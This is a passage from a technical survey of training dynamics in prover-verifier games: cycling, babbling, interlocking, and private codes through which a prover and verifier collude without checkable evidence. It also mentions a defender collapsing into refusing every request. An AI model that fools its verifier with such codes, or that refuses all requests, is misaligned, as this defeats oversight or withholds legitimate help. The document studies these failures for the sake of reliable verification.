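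They proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds in continuous time, even if the players use different penalties. The proof follows a small region of starting points as the players learn. In suitable coordinates, the region changes shape but not volume, so it can't shrink to a point. Another quantity stays constant along each path and stops it from escaping to infinity. In the spot-check game with plain gradients, that quantity is *x*² + *y*². Henri Poincaré had shown in 1890 that motion with these two properties keeps returning close to where it started.

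If no equilibrium uses certain options, the players gradually abandon them and may keep cycling among the rest. For example, suppose the proof had a third step where any flaw would be obvious without inspection. The prover would learn not to put flaws there and the verifier would learn not to inspect it, but they would keep cycling over the first two steps. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that these learning rules can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomness.

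A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in hindsight. Under these rules, average regret shrinks to zero even as the players circle, so low regret doesn't show that training has settled.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended the negative result beyond zero-sum games. An equilibrium is *strict* if each player has exactly one best response, which means that neither player randomises. The paper proved that under the same family of rules, an equilibrium that isn't strict cannot be both stable and attracting. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) reached the same conclusion for players that receive noisy feedback or see only their own payoffs.

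This is a problem for spot checks, which work only if the prover can't predict them. The equilibrium that makes them sound is mixed, so these learning rules won't settle there. The perfect protocols discussed earlier aren't strict equilibria either, since a prover with a false claim does equally badly whatever it sends, but training can still find one. In the erasure game, the good equilibria form a line, and training can succeed by reaching any point on it.

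Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) give a version of the impossibility theorem described earlier in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, for fixed rules that leave players in place once they reach an equilibrium. They define such a rule as convergent if some quantity falls along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. Their counterexample is a game with three moves per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategies has no hole, so if every path flowed into the loop as the definition requires, a narrow band around the loop would have no hole either. The band does have one, so some paths must behave differently.

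Milionis and colleagues also found a range of games close to that one in which no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The original theorem doesn't cover the spot-check game because that game has a single, isolated equilibrium.

### The same circle in a GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this circling in a GAN with only two parameters, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator scores any number by multiplying it by a slope, ψ. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

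Suppose the generator starts with a positive θ. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which gives lower numbers higher scores, so the generator moves down toward 0. When it reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest. The generator's output is now identical to the real data, so nothing pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side.

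With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant. Near the equilibrium, each simultaneous step of size *h* multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + *h*²*f*′(0)², where *f*′(0) is the slope at zero of the function used in the loss. If that slope is 2, the squared distance grows at the same rate as in the spot-check game. Training the two players at different speeds didn't make the Dirac-GAN converge either.

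Mescheder and colleagues argue that this can happen in real GANs if the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible data, as natural images may. Earlier work had proved local convergence under suitable assumptions when the data fill the space. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer loss function produces the same circles as the original unless the designer adds a penalty.

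### Changing the updates

As in the earlier example with the product *xy*, taking turns prevents the outward spiral but not the circling. In the spot-check game with η = 0.1, players who start at *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0 always stay at a distance of about 0.38 to 0.42 from equilibrium. At the worst moments, a fresh prover can therefore still fool the verifier about 90% of the time.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating play stays bounded and keeps returning near its starting point in all zero-sum games of this product form, if the steps aren't too large. They also proved that a player that takes turns has bounded total regret whatever its opponent does.

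*Optimistic* updates can remove the cycle altogether. A player adds a correction based on how its gradient has just changed:

new *x* = *x* − 2η × (current gradient) + η × (previous gradient)

This is an ordinary step when the gradient is steady, but a shorter one when the gradient is weakening because the opponent has started to turn, so the player starts slowing down before it overshoots. In the spot-check game with η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 4.2% per step instead of growing by 4%. Starting from *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0, the players are within 0.01 of equilibrium after about 175 steps, and no fresh prover can then fool the verifier more than 51% of the time.

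*Extragradient* updates have a similar effect. Both players take a trial step, calculate their gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original point. This shrinks the squared distance by about 3.8% per step in the spot-check game, but each step requires two gradient calculations.

In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) proved that optimistic updates bring the latest strategies to equilibrium in zero-sum games of the product form. They also trained an image-generating GAN with an optimistic version of Adam, a standard training algorithm, and its images scored better on a measure of quality than those from a GAN trained with ordinary Adam. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened the theoretical result by proving that the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially, under a condition that rules out flat directions.

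The guarantee also covers a broader class of games. Leonid Popov proved in 1980 that optimistic gradient steps converge in smooth zero-sum games if each player's loss is convex in its own strategy, as Orabona (2026) points out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. The result was not widely known, and later researchers proved weaker versions of it. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that an extragradient method converges in a class of problems that includes some without this convexity.

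Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, and the full prover-verifier game isn't zero-sum. There is good reason to try optimism when training a verifier, but these proofs don't guarantee that it will work.

### Penalties and reference policies

Another approach changes the game to give each player a reason to stop cycling. Reinforcement learning for language models often penalises a model for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model before this training. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, include such a penalty when they train a model to solve small games.

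In the spot-check game, a penalty can make play converge even with simultaneous updates. Suppose each player's loss includes (μ/2) times its squared distance from a reference strategy, and both references are the even mix. With step size η = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by 5.75% per step. At this step size, a penalty below about μ = 0.2 is too weak to stop the spiral.

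But nobody normally knows the equilibrium in advance, and a poor reference changes where training settles. Suppose the verifier's reference puts 90% of inspections on step 1, while the prover's is the even mix. With μ = 0.5, training settles where the verifier inspects step 1 about 52% of the time, so a fresh prover gains little. With μ = 2, the verifier settles on inspecting step 1 70% of the time, and a fresh prover can fool it 70% of the time. A stronger penalty makes training more stable but keeps more of the reference's weaknesses.

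Updating the reference removes this bias in the spot-check game. After training settles, both players' current strategies become their new references, and training starts again. With μ = 0.5, each round reduces the distance between the references and the equilibrium by about three quarters.

GAN researchers have also found that the effect of a gradient penalty depends on the value it pulls the gradient toward. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training converges locally, under certain assumptions, if the penalty pulls the discriminator's gradient toward zero, which is its value at equilibrium. In the simple example used by Daskalakis and colleagues, a penalty that pulls the size of the gradient toward 1 narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it. The gradient's size at equilibrium isn't 1 in these small games.

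### Averages and pools of past opponents

Averaging has the oldest guarantee. In zero-sum games with convex losses and bounded strategies, the average of the strategies played comes within about 1/√T of equilibrium after T steps if the step size is also about 1/√T. Averaging is easy in the spot-check game because a strategy is a single probability.

A network's strategy depends on its weights in a much more complicated way. If one verifier has learned to inspect step 1 and another to inspect step 2, a network with the average of their weights might not inspect either step properly. Daskalakis and colleagues reject weight averaging because the guarantee depends on a convexity that networks lack.

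It would be safer to average the verifiers' behaviour by saving many versions of the verifier and choosing one at random for each claim, after the prover has sent its proof. If the saved versions cover the full spot-check cycle evenly, they inspect each step half the time overall, and no prover can fool them more than half the time. The team has to choose again for every claim, because a prover can learn to exploit a version that stays in use.

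Past provers can also be saved and used as opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *fictitious self-play*, which trains a player against a uniform mix of all its past opponents to overcome cycles. Many of those opponents are weak, so much of the training is wasted. A prioritised version chooses opponents according to the player's win rate *w* against them. Weighting them by (1 − *w*)ᵖ favours the hardest opponents, and weighting them by *w*(1 − *w*) favours those of similar strength.

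Training against a pool of past provers helps a verifier keep catching old attacks. If one verifier can learn to catch them all, that may stop the cycling. In the spot-check game no verifier can, because it inspects only one step at a time. A verifier that best-responds to the whole pool always inspects the step where past provers put more of their flaws. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if both players respond to each other's history in this way, their average play approaches equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. But the latest verifier still inspects one predictable step, so a new prover could fool it every time.

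| Method in the spot-check game, η = 0.1 | Squared distance from equilibrium | What approaches equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | Grows by 4% per step until the players reach the edges | The average, approximately |
| Alternating steps | Stays within a narrow band | The average |
| Optimistic steps | Shrinks by about 4.2% per step | The latest strategies |
| Extragradient steps | Shrinks by about 3.8% per step | The latest strategies |
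| Penalty with μ = 0.5 and both references at the even mix | Shrinks by 5.75% per step | The latest strategies |
| Best responses to all past opponents | Stays large | The average |

### Which kind of convergence a verifier needs

Convergence of the average is enough for calculating an equilibrium or deploying a random mixture of saved verifiers. A team that deploys a single set of weights needs the latest strategies to converge, which researchers call *last-iterate convergence*.

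*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) also defines two weaker kinds of convergence. *Random-iterate convergence* means that a step chosen at random from the training run is close to equilibrium on average. *Best-iterate convergence* means that at least one step is close.

On a spot-check cycle of radius 0.4, a fresh prover can fool the final verifier between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on when training stops. It can fool a randomly chosen verifier from the cycle about 75% of the time on average. The best verifier in the cycle is as good as the one at equilibrium, but the training figures don't show which one it is. Finding it would require testing the saved verifiers against fresh provers.

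The last iterate can converge more slowly than the average of the iterates. For the extragradient method in smooth zero-sum games with convex losses, *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) cites rates of 1/√K for the last iterate and 1/K for the average after K steps. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold would therefore take a hundred times as many steps for the last iterate, but only ten times as many for the average.

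The choice of algorithm can matter even more. *Multiplicative weights* is a common alternative to gradient steps, in which a player multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that depends on its payoff. Orabona proved that the optimistic version converges in the last iterate under essentially the same conditions as Popov's theorem. But Cai and colleagues report that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow even when each player has only two moves, whereas the optimistic gradient method has a guaranteed rate of about 1/√T in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

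Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the slowness to equilibria in which some options have very low probabilities. In 1,500-step runs on two games, the algorithm converged much more slowly when the equilibrium was a 90–10 mix than when it was even. Each step makes very little progress near the edge of the strategy space, and the number of steps required can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

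A spot-check game can easily have a lopsided equilibrium. Suppose the verifier always notices a flaw when it inspects step 2, but notices only one in nine when it inspects step 1. At equilibrium, both players choose step 1 with probability 0.9. The verifier still has to inspect step 2 occasionally, and optimistic multiplicative weights can take a very long time to learn rare checks like this.

### Self-play between language models

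Language models show some clear cases of instability, but a clean cycle like the one in the spot-check game is harder to find.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports self-play in a game where one player hides and the other seeks. In one run, a model trained on matches against a frozen copy of itself. It then beat a simple opponent, which repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, by about 27 points per 50-round match. It was roughly even with a more sophisticated opponent and lost to GPT-5.4 by 10 to 12 points. Its performance didn't improve steadily over the six checkpoints tested. In another experiment, the researchers updated the frozen opponent between rounds of training. When the model played itself, the seeker's advantage over the hider grew from 6.8 to 17 points.

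*GPT-Red* (2026) is evidence against cycling. It trains an attacker to find inputs that make a defender model misbehave, while the defender learns to resist them. The paper describes this self-play as healthy and stable, and the defender also became more robust on tests held out from training. Attacks became more diverse when the attacker trained against several defenders instead of the single one used in preliminary experiments. These results show that adversarial training can make lasting progress, at least when the defender isn't limited to checking one part of its input. Replaying early attacks against late defenders would directly test for cycling, because a cycling defender would start losing to attacks it had already learned to resist.

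Fluctuating scores aren't necessarily a bad sign. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), teacher models set problems for a population of student models, whose success rates oscillated throughout training. A single model that set its own problems had a smooth, nearly perfect training curve because it had learned to set them at a convenient level for itself. It did worse on held-out tests, and its outputs had lost almost all their variety.

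Some fluctuations come from too little data. *SkyNet* (2026), which trains game-playing agents that aren't language models, found that win rates swung between 25% and 87.5% when each round of training used only four games. The swings disappeared after the researchers increased this to 32 games, added a pool of past opponents and changed the schedule for the agents' planning simulations. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the pool contributed.

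Self-play can also collapse instead of cycling. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study which found that models that generate their own training problems normally collapse if the system doesn't filter its training data well or if its rewards aren't tied to something real. A defender, for example, can collapse into refusing every request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this by including harmless requests in the defender's training and rewarding it for answering them helpfully. In a prover-verifier game, including true claims similarly keeps the verifier from rejecting everything.

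Training can stall because of how the rewards are calculated. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and reinforces the outputs that score above that average. Nie and colleagues examined a zero-sum version in which each output plays both sides of the game, earning *r* on one side and −*r* on the other. If both rewards go into the same group, the average is zero and the two effects on that output cancel exactly. The model then learns nothing about strategy, and any penalty for leaving the reference policy pulls it back toward that policy. A prover and a verifier produce different outputs, so they avoid this particular cancellation, but the example shows that a flat training curve can come from a missing gradient instead of an equilibrium.

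## When the verifier learns to ignore the prover

Training can also stall at a babbling equilibrium, where the prover's messages carry no information and the verifier ignores them. Neither network can then improve its own payoff by changing its strategy alone.

When the prover and verifier are neural networks, neither receives a gradient that would end the stalemate. If the verifier ignores the prover's messages, changing them can't change the verdict, so the prover's gradient is zero. The verifier learns to use a message only if the message helps predict the verifier's errors, and a message unrelated to the input can't do that.

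Networks start with random weights, so in practice neither gradient is exactly zero. Whether training gets stuck depends on whether a weak correlation between message and label grows or fades.

### Two states and two signals

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this problem in 1969. A sender sees which of two equally likely states has occurred and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so they only have to coordinate, as a prover and verifier do when a claim is true.

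Let *s* be half the difference between the probability of A in state 1 and its probability in state 2. Let *r* be half the difference between the probability that the receiver guesses state 1 after A and the probability that it does so after B. The chance of a correct guess is then

½ + 2*sr*

The sender's slope is 2*r* and the receiver's is 2*s*. Both are zero at *s* = *r* = 0, where the players babble, but a small disturbance is enough for them to escape. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the sum *s* + *r* grows by 20% per step, while the difference between them shrinks by 20%. If *s* starts at 0.01 and *r* at 0, the players reach a perfect code after about 26 steps. If *s* starts a hundred times smaller, they need about 51. They return to babbling only if *s* = −*r* at the start.

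In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved that even very crude learners escape the equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the signal. The sender has an urn for each state and chooses its signal by drawing a ball marked A or B. The receiver has an urn for each signal and chooses its guess by drawing a ball marked 1 or 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Both players put back the ball they drew, and if the guess was correct, each adds another of the same kind. With probability 1, the share of correct guesses approaches 100%, and each of the two possible codes emerges half the time.

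The proof follows a measure of correlation,

Q = *x*₁ₐ*x*₂ᵦ − *x*₁ᵦ*x*₂ₐ

where *x*₁ₐ is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when the signals carry no information, and ¼ or −¼ when the code is perfect. On average, Q moves away from zero in whichever direction it already points, and the randomness of the draws keeps it from balancing at zero. Each new ball matters less as the urns fill up, however, and the theorem doesn't say how long success will take.

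It also requires the states to be equally likely. When Argiento and colleagues simulated unequal probabilities, the receiver could end up ignoring the signal and always guessing the more common state. In *Signals*, Skyrms describes a similar contrast for evolving populations. Babbling is unstable when the states are equally likely, but he calls unequal probabilities "bad news".

In the two-signal game, suppose state 1 occurs 80% of the time and the signals are almost random. The receiver does better by guessing state 1 after either signal, so it soon does this every time, and the sender's slope becomes zero. Guessing state 2 after B would be better only if B were more than four times as common in state 2 as in state 1, but the sender's signals no longer change, so the receiver keeps guessing correctly only 80% of the time.

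A verifier that reports a probability and minimises its log loss doesn't have this problem. It starts by giving state 1 a probability of 80% after either signal, but even a faint correlation between signal and state makes it raise one of these probabilities and lower the other. The sender then has a reason to strengthen the correlation. A verifier that learns from yes-or-no verdicts is more likely to get stuck on the more common one, and some language-model verifiers trained by expert iteration have come to reject nearly everything.

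### Codes that only partly work

With more than two states, learners can settle on a code that is better than babbling but far from perfect. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the urn model to any number of signals and equally likely states. They proved that the expected payoff still tends to rise until it levels off, though this may happen below the maximum.

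To describe the possible outcomes, draw a line between a state and a signal if the players keep using them together. Hu and colleagues proved that a pattern of lines can emerge with positive probability if it meets two conditions:

- Every state and every signal has at least one line.
- Each connected group contains only one state or only one signal.

If a group has several states but only one signal, the receiver has to guess among the states. Having several signals for a single state does no harm, because they all mean the same thing. On average, the receiver gets one state right per group, so its success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states.

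For example, a sender with three states and three signals might use signal 1 for states 1 and 2, and signals 2 and 3 for state 3. The receiver is then right two-thirds of the time. Argiento and colleagues had seen simulations approach this pattern but doubted it could last, and the later theorem shows that it can. With ten states and ten signals, nine states could share one signal while the tenth uses the other nine, for a success rate of only 20%. The theorem establishes only that such a bad outcome has a nonzero probability, not how likely it is. Complete babbling fails the second condition because it connects every state with every signal.

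Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) found a similar problem under the replicator equation, a model of evolution in which strategies spread faster the more their payoff exceeds the average. A significant portion of starting points led to partial communication, even though the sender and receiver had identical interests. Small changes to the model affect how much this matters. In games with two signals, for instance, the mutation rate can determine whether partial communication is stable.

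A verifier could also learn to read some of the prover's messages and guess at the rest. Its accuracy would rise and then level off at a level that is easy to mistake for the best it can do on the task.

### False claims can erase the correlation

The sender in Lewis's game always wants the receiver to know the truth, but a prover with a false claim doesn't want the verifier to know it, and this can reverse the result.

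Suppose half the claims are true and the prover can send A or B with any claim. At first, by chance, it sends A with 51% of true claims and 49% of false ones. A verifier that best-responds gives a claim a 51% probability of being true after A and 49% after B. Because A is slightly more persuasive, the prover has the same reason to send it with a false claim as with a true one. If the prover raises both rates in equal steps, they stay two percentage points apart until it sends A with every true claim. It then starts sending A with the remaining false claims too, until every claim comes with A and the verifier returns to 50%.

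The erasure game avoids this because its rules guarantee that a 1 is true. Without such a rule, the verifier has to learn to check messages, and it can only learn to check the kinds it receives.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, explains why conflicting interests discourage a receiver from listening to a sender. Sending an ordinary message doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit it to anything, and the message has no built-in connection to the facts. The sender can therefore use messages purely for its own benefit, which gives the receiver a reason to stop paying attention.

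*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) measured how much the interests of a sender and receiver can conflict while they still learn to communicate through reinforcement learning. Each has its own target on a circle and wants the receiver to choose a point near it. Their interests coincide when the targets are 0° apart, and at 180° one player's gain is always the other's loss. Communication fell as the angle grew, and was negligible from about 120° and absent at 180°.

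Geometry suggests why it should fade somewhere in this range. If the receiver guesses at random, it misses the sender's target by 90° on average. With full information, it goes to its own target and misses the sender's by the angle between the two targets. Full disclosure is therefore better for the sender than silence only when that angle is below 90°.

These angles can't be converted into a safe proportion of false claims, because the circle game has the same degree of conflict in every round, whereas a prover and verifier conflict only over false claims. The result does show that learners can communicate despite some conflict, even when the receiver can't check messages.

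### Interlocking

The closest neural experiments come from *selective rationalization*, a method for showing which part of a text a classifier relied on. One network, the generator, selects a small part of the text, such as a sentence, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from that part alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate classification, so neither is rewarded for deceiving the other.

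*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) showed that the two networks can nevertheless trap each other in a worse equilibrium. Suppose the first of two sentences is more informative, but the generator starts by selecting the second. The predictor learns to use the second sentence and never sees the first. If the generator then tries the first, the predictor does poorly on it and the loss rises, so the generator goes back to the second. In the paper's example, both players get −1 if they settle on the first sentence and −2 if they settle on the second. The generator gets −10 if it switches to the first before the predictor adapts.

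These two players communicate, unlike babbling players, but they are stuck with poor evidence. The paper proves that once the predictor best-responds, the loss is a concave function of the generator's selection probabilities. For any fixed predictor, the loss changes linearly as the generator shifts probability from one sentence to the other. Choosing the best predictor at each point means following the lowest of these lines, which gives a curve that bends downward. The low points of such a curve are at its ends, so always selecting the worse sentence can be a local minimum.

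The researchers deliberately induced the problem with beer reviews. The task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate, but the first sentence of a review usually describes appearance. That sentence contained the right evidence for aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews, and for palate in 0.2%. The researchers trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then trained both networks together. The table compares the ordinary method with the paper's proposed fix, A2R.

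| Rating and passes on first sentences | Ordinary: selects first sentence | Ordinary: accuracy | A2R: selects first sentence | A2R: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 14.5% | 82.6% | 10.4% | 84.5% |
| Aroma, 15 | 31.2% | 80.4% | 35.7% | 81.8% |
| Aroma, 20 | 80.5% | 76.8% | 41.5% | 80.0% |
| Palate, 10 | 63.9% | 77.3% | 27.5% | 82.8% |
| Palate, 15 | 83.1% | 77.1% | 58.0% | 80.9% |
| Palate, 20 | 100.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% | 76.7% |

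Accuracy is a poor warning sign. In the last row, the ordinary generator selected the wrong sentence almost every time, yet the predictor was still right about three-quarters of the time because ratings for different qualities of a beer tend to be correlated.

A misleading clue had a similar effect. The researchers started each review with a comma or a full stop, and the choice of mark matched the correct label 80% of the time. The ordinary generator then chose the first sentence in at least 99.9% of reviews for both ratings, although the real evidence would have allowed higher accuracy. With A2R, the generator chose it in about 30% of reviews.

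A2R adds a second predictor, which receives all the sentences, weighted by the generator's selection probabilities. The generator learns from this predictor's loss and from a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Because the new predictor receives even the sentences that the generator rarely selects, it can learn how useful they are. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this predictor's loss is convex in the weights, which removes the false minima at the ends of their range. After training, only the original predictor is used, so the classification still depends only on the selected text.

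On the unaltered reviews, A2R raised the score for agreement with human-selected evidence from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. But the method failed in the hardest case in the table, and removing the penalty for disagreement didn't help. The researchers suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to learn anything new.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and requires tuning the strength of its penalty. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, avoid joint training by training the generator and predictor separately. They search for a good pair with a genetic algorithm, which varies and selects candidate solutions. In their experiments on one synthetic and one real dataset,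 this did better than several leading methods.

A verifier trained for a long time with a weak prover could get stuck in the same way. It would be good at using weak messages but bad at using better ones, so the prover would not be rewarded for improving them.

### What favours useful messages

The simplest influence on the outcome is any correlation between messages and labels at the start of training. Argiento and colleagues proved that this correlation tends to grow, but their proof covers only the case of two equally likely states and players with the same interests.

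Pretraining the prover is one way to create this correlation. Anil and colleagues gave their prover two extra outputs, one for answering the question and one for reconstructing the input, and trained these before the game began. The pretraining made no difference in the erasure game, probably because the task was so simple. On the blue-plus task, learning to answer the question sped up training considerably, while learning to reconstruct the image had no significant effect.

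Pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made the results worse, so the researchers stopped after 100 steps, when it was right about 80% of the time. They connect the worse results with *neural collapse*, in which a fully trained classifier represents all the examples of a class in nearly the same way. That could be harmful here because the prover has to give the verifier the position of the blue plus, which varies from image to image.

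Anil and colleagues present both pretraining and extra verifier updates as heuristics that make training faster and more consistent but aren't essential. The beer experiments show that pretraining can also make a bad outcome more likely, although they pretrained the predictor, not the generator.

Lewis's game doesn't explain why the extra updates should go to the verifier. Near babbling, the speed of escape depends on the product of the two learning rates, so five times as many updates for either player would make escape about √5, or 2.2, times as fast. Extra updates probably help more when they go to the verifier because the prover can make false claims. If the verifier happens to favour one message at the start, a fast prover will begin sending it with every claim, and the initial correlation may disappear before the verifier has learned to use it. The convergence proof for the erasure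 game assumes a fast verifier, but nobody has proved that extra verifier updates prevent babbling in larger networks.

The penalties that can stop cycling, which discourage players from leaving a reference strategy, may also favour useful messages. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses them to choose among a language model's possible answers. The generator is told whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which kind the generator was told to give. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right.

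Coordination alone doesn't make the answers true. When asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could use "Nairobi" to mean correct and "Honolulu" to mean incorrect. If the discriminator used the same code, both players would get the highest possible reward, and neither could gain by changing.

Jacob and colleagues therefore take the players' starting strategies from the language model's own judgements and subtract a penalty from each player's reward:

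λ × (KL divergence from the starting strategy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under the learning rule, average play provably approaches a set of equilibria of the penalised game, although these are a broader kind than Nash equilibria. Each player's average strategy also stays within roughly 1/λ of where it started.

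In Lewis's game, such a penalty can help or hurt. Suppose the penalty is (μ/2) times the squared distance from the starting value of *s* or *r*. If both start at zero and μ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the benefit of coordinating, and babbling becomes stable. If both start at 0.1, a penalty with μ = 4 lets them rise only to 0.2, where the receiver is right 58% of the time. With μ = 1, they reach a perfect code. A penalty preserves whatever meaning the messages start with, so it helps only if they already have some.

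The experiments support the method as a way to select answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the discriminator's final strategy raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 47.3% under the standard ranking method to 58.3%. The much larger LLaMA-65B scored 56.0%. But the model's weights never change, so these results don't show whether the penalty would prevent babbling while two networks are learning.

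The method's performance also depends on which player the penalties keep closer to its starting strategy. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.1% with equal penalties, below the 69.2% that its initial discriminator achieved alone. A weaker penalty on the generator and a stronger one on the discriminator raised the score to 70.6%.

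## When prover and verifier settle on a private code

A prover and verifier that escape babbling may still settle on a *private code*, a learned convention by which messages reveal the label without giving checkable evidence. The code in which "Nairobi" means "correct" is one example.

When a prover and verifier settle on a private code, people often call it collusion. They use the same word when several provers coordinate to fool a verifier, and when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

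| | Who gains | Who loses | Can learners get there without intending to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prover and verifier share a code | Both, if both are rewarded for correct labels | Anyone who treats the messages as evidence or uses the verifier with a different prover | Yes, if the prover can work out the label and nothing penalises the code |
| Several provers coordinate | The provers | The verifier | Yes, if the provers share a reward; opposing rewards discourage it |
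| Sellers keep prices high | The sellers | Their customers | Yes, simulated sellers do it by trial and error |

### Signalling by choosing words

The simplest private codes come from selective rationalization, in which the generator and predictor share a reward for accuracy. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described how the two can earn that reward even when the selected words contain no evidence for the label. The generator reads the whole text, works out the label, and selects the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then recover the label from the word's position alone. Selecting a comma for one label and a full stop for the other would work equally well.

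The paper calls settling on a private code *degeneration*. Interlocked players get stuck with poor evidence and lose accuracy, but players using a private code can be perfectly accurate, so the training loss does not reveal the problem.

One experiment used descriptions of how beers look. A classifier that read the full text was right 82.3% of the time. A generator that could select only about a fifth of the words tended to pick colours, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", and its predictor was right 76.4% of the time. The researchers suspected that the generator had divided the colours into two groups, one for each label. Most descriptions begin with a colour, so this code would nearly always be available. The evidence is indirect because colour may also be a genuine clue to the rating.

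In a more convincing experiment, the researchers gave the generator a label predicted from the full text, which makes a code easier to learn. When the generator selected 10% of each review, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, nearly as high as with the full text. But the share of selected words that matched human-marked evidence fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. On the descriptions of appearance, a separate classifier predicted the label from the leftover words 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% after a random selection, so this generator left more evidence behind than random selection did.

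The proposed remedy adds an adversary that tries to predict the label from the words the generator leaves out. The generator is penalized unless the adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. With this penalty, the generator that was given the predicted label still reached 86.2% accuracy on the full reviews, and the match with human-marked evidence recovered to 85.7%.

A prover that knows the answer is in the same position as that generator. Pretraining a prover to solve the problem can help it escape babbling, but it also gives the prover the knowledge it needs to form a private code with the verifier.

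### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

If a code isn't tied to evidence, a dishonest prover can use it too. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) include such a prover in the setup of *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Arthur, the verifier, is a classifier that sees a small part of an input and either names the input's class or answers "Don't know". Merlin, the honest prover, selects a part that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana, the dishonest one, selects a part that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part he sees.

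Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur would always be right. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

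The prover's false claims have the same effect in Anil and colleagues' game. In both designs, the verifier must not be able to recognise honest messages by an irrelevant clue, such as their style.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's selections are by their *average precision*. Merlin selects part of a random picture, and a second picture is drawn at random from all those that contain the same part. The average precision is the probability that the two pictures belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, it is 50% for the sea-and-sky code and 100% for perfect evidence.

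Their first theorem assumes that Arthur and Morgana play as well as possible against a given Merlin. Arthur fails on a picture if Merlin can't convince him of the right class or Morgana can convince him of the wrong one. If he fails on a fraction ε of the pictures, Merlin's selections determine the class of the rest. To see why, suppose that a selection Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a picture shows a boat also appears in an island picture. Morgana could show it there and make Arthur answer "boat", so the island picture is already among the failures.

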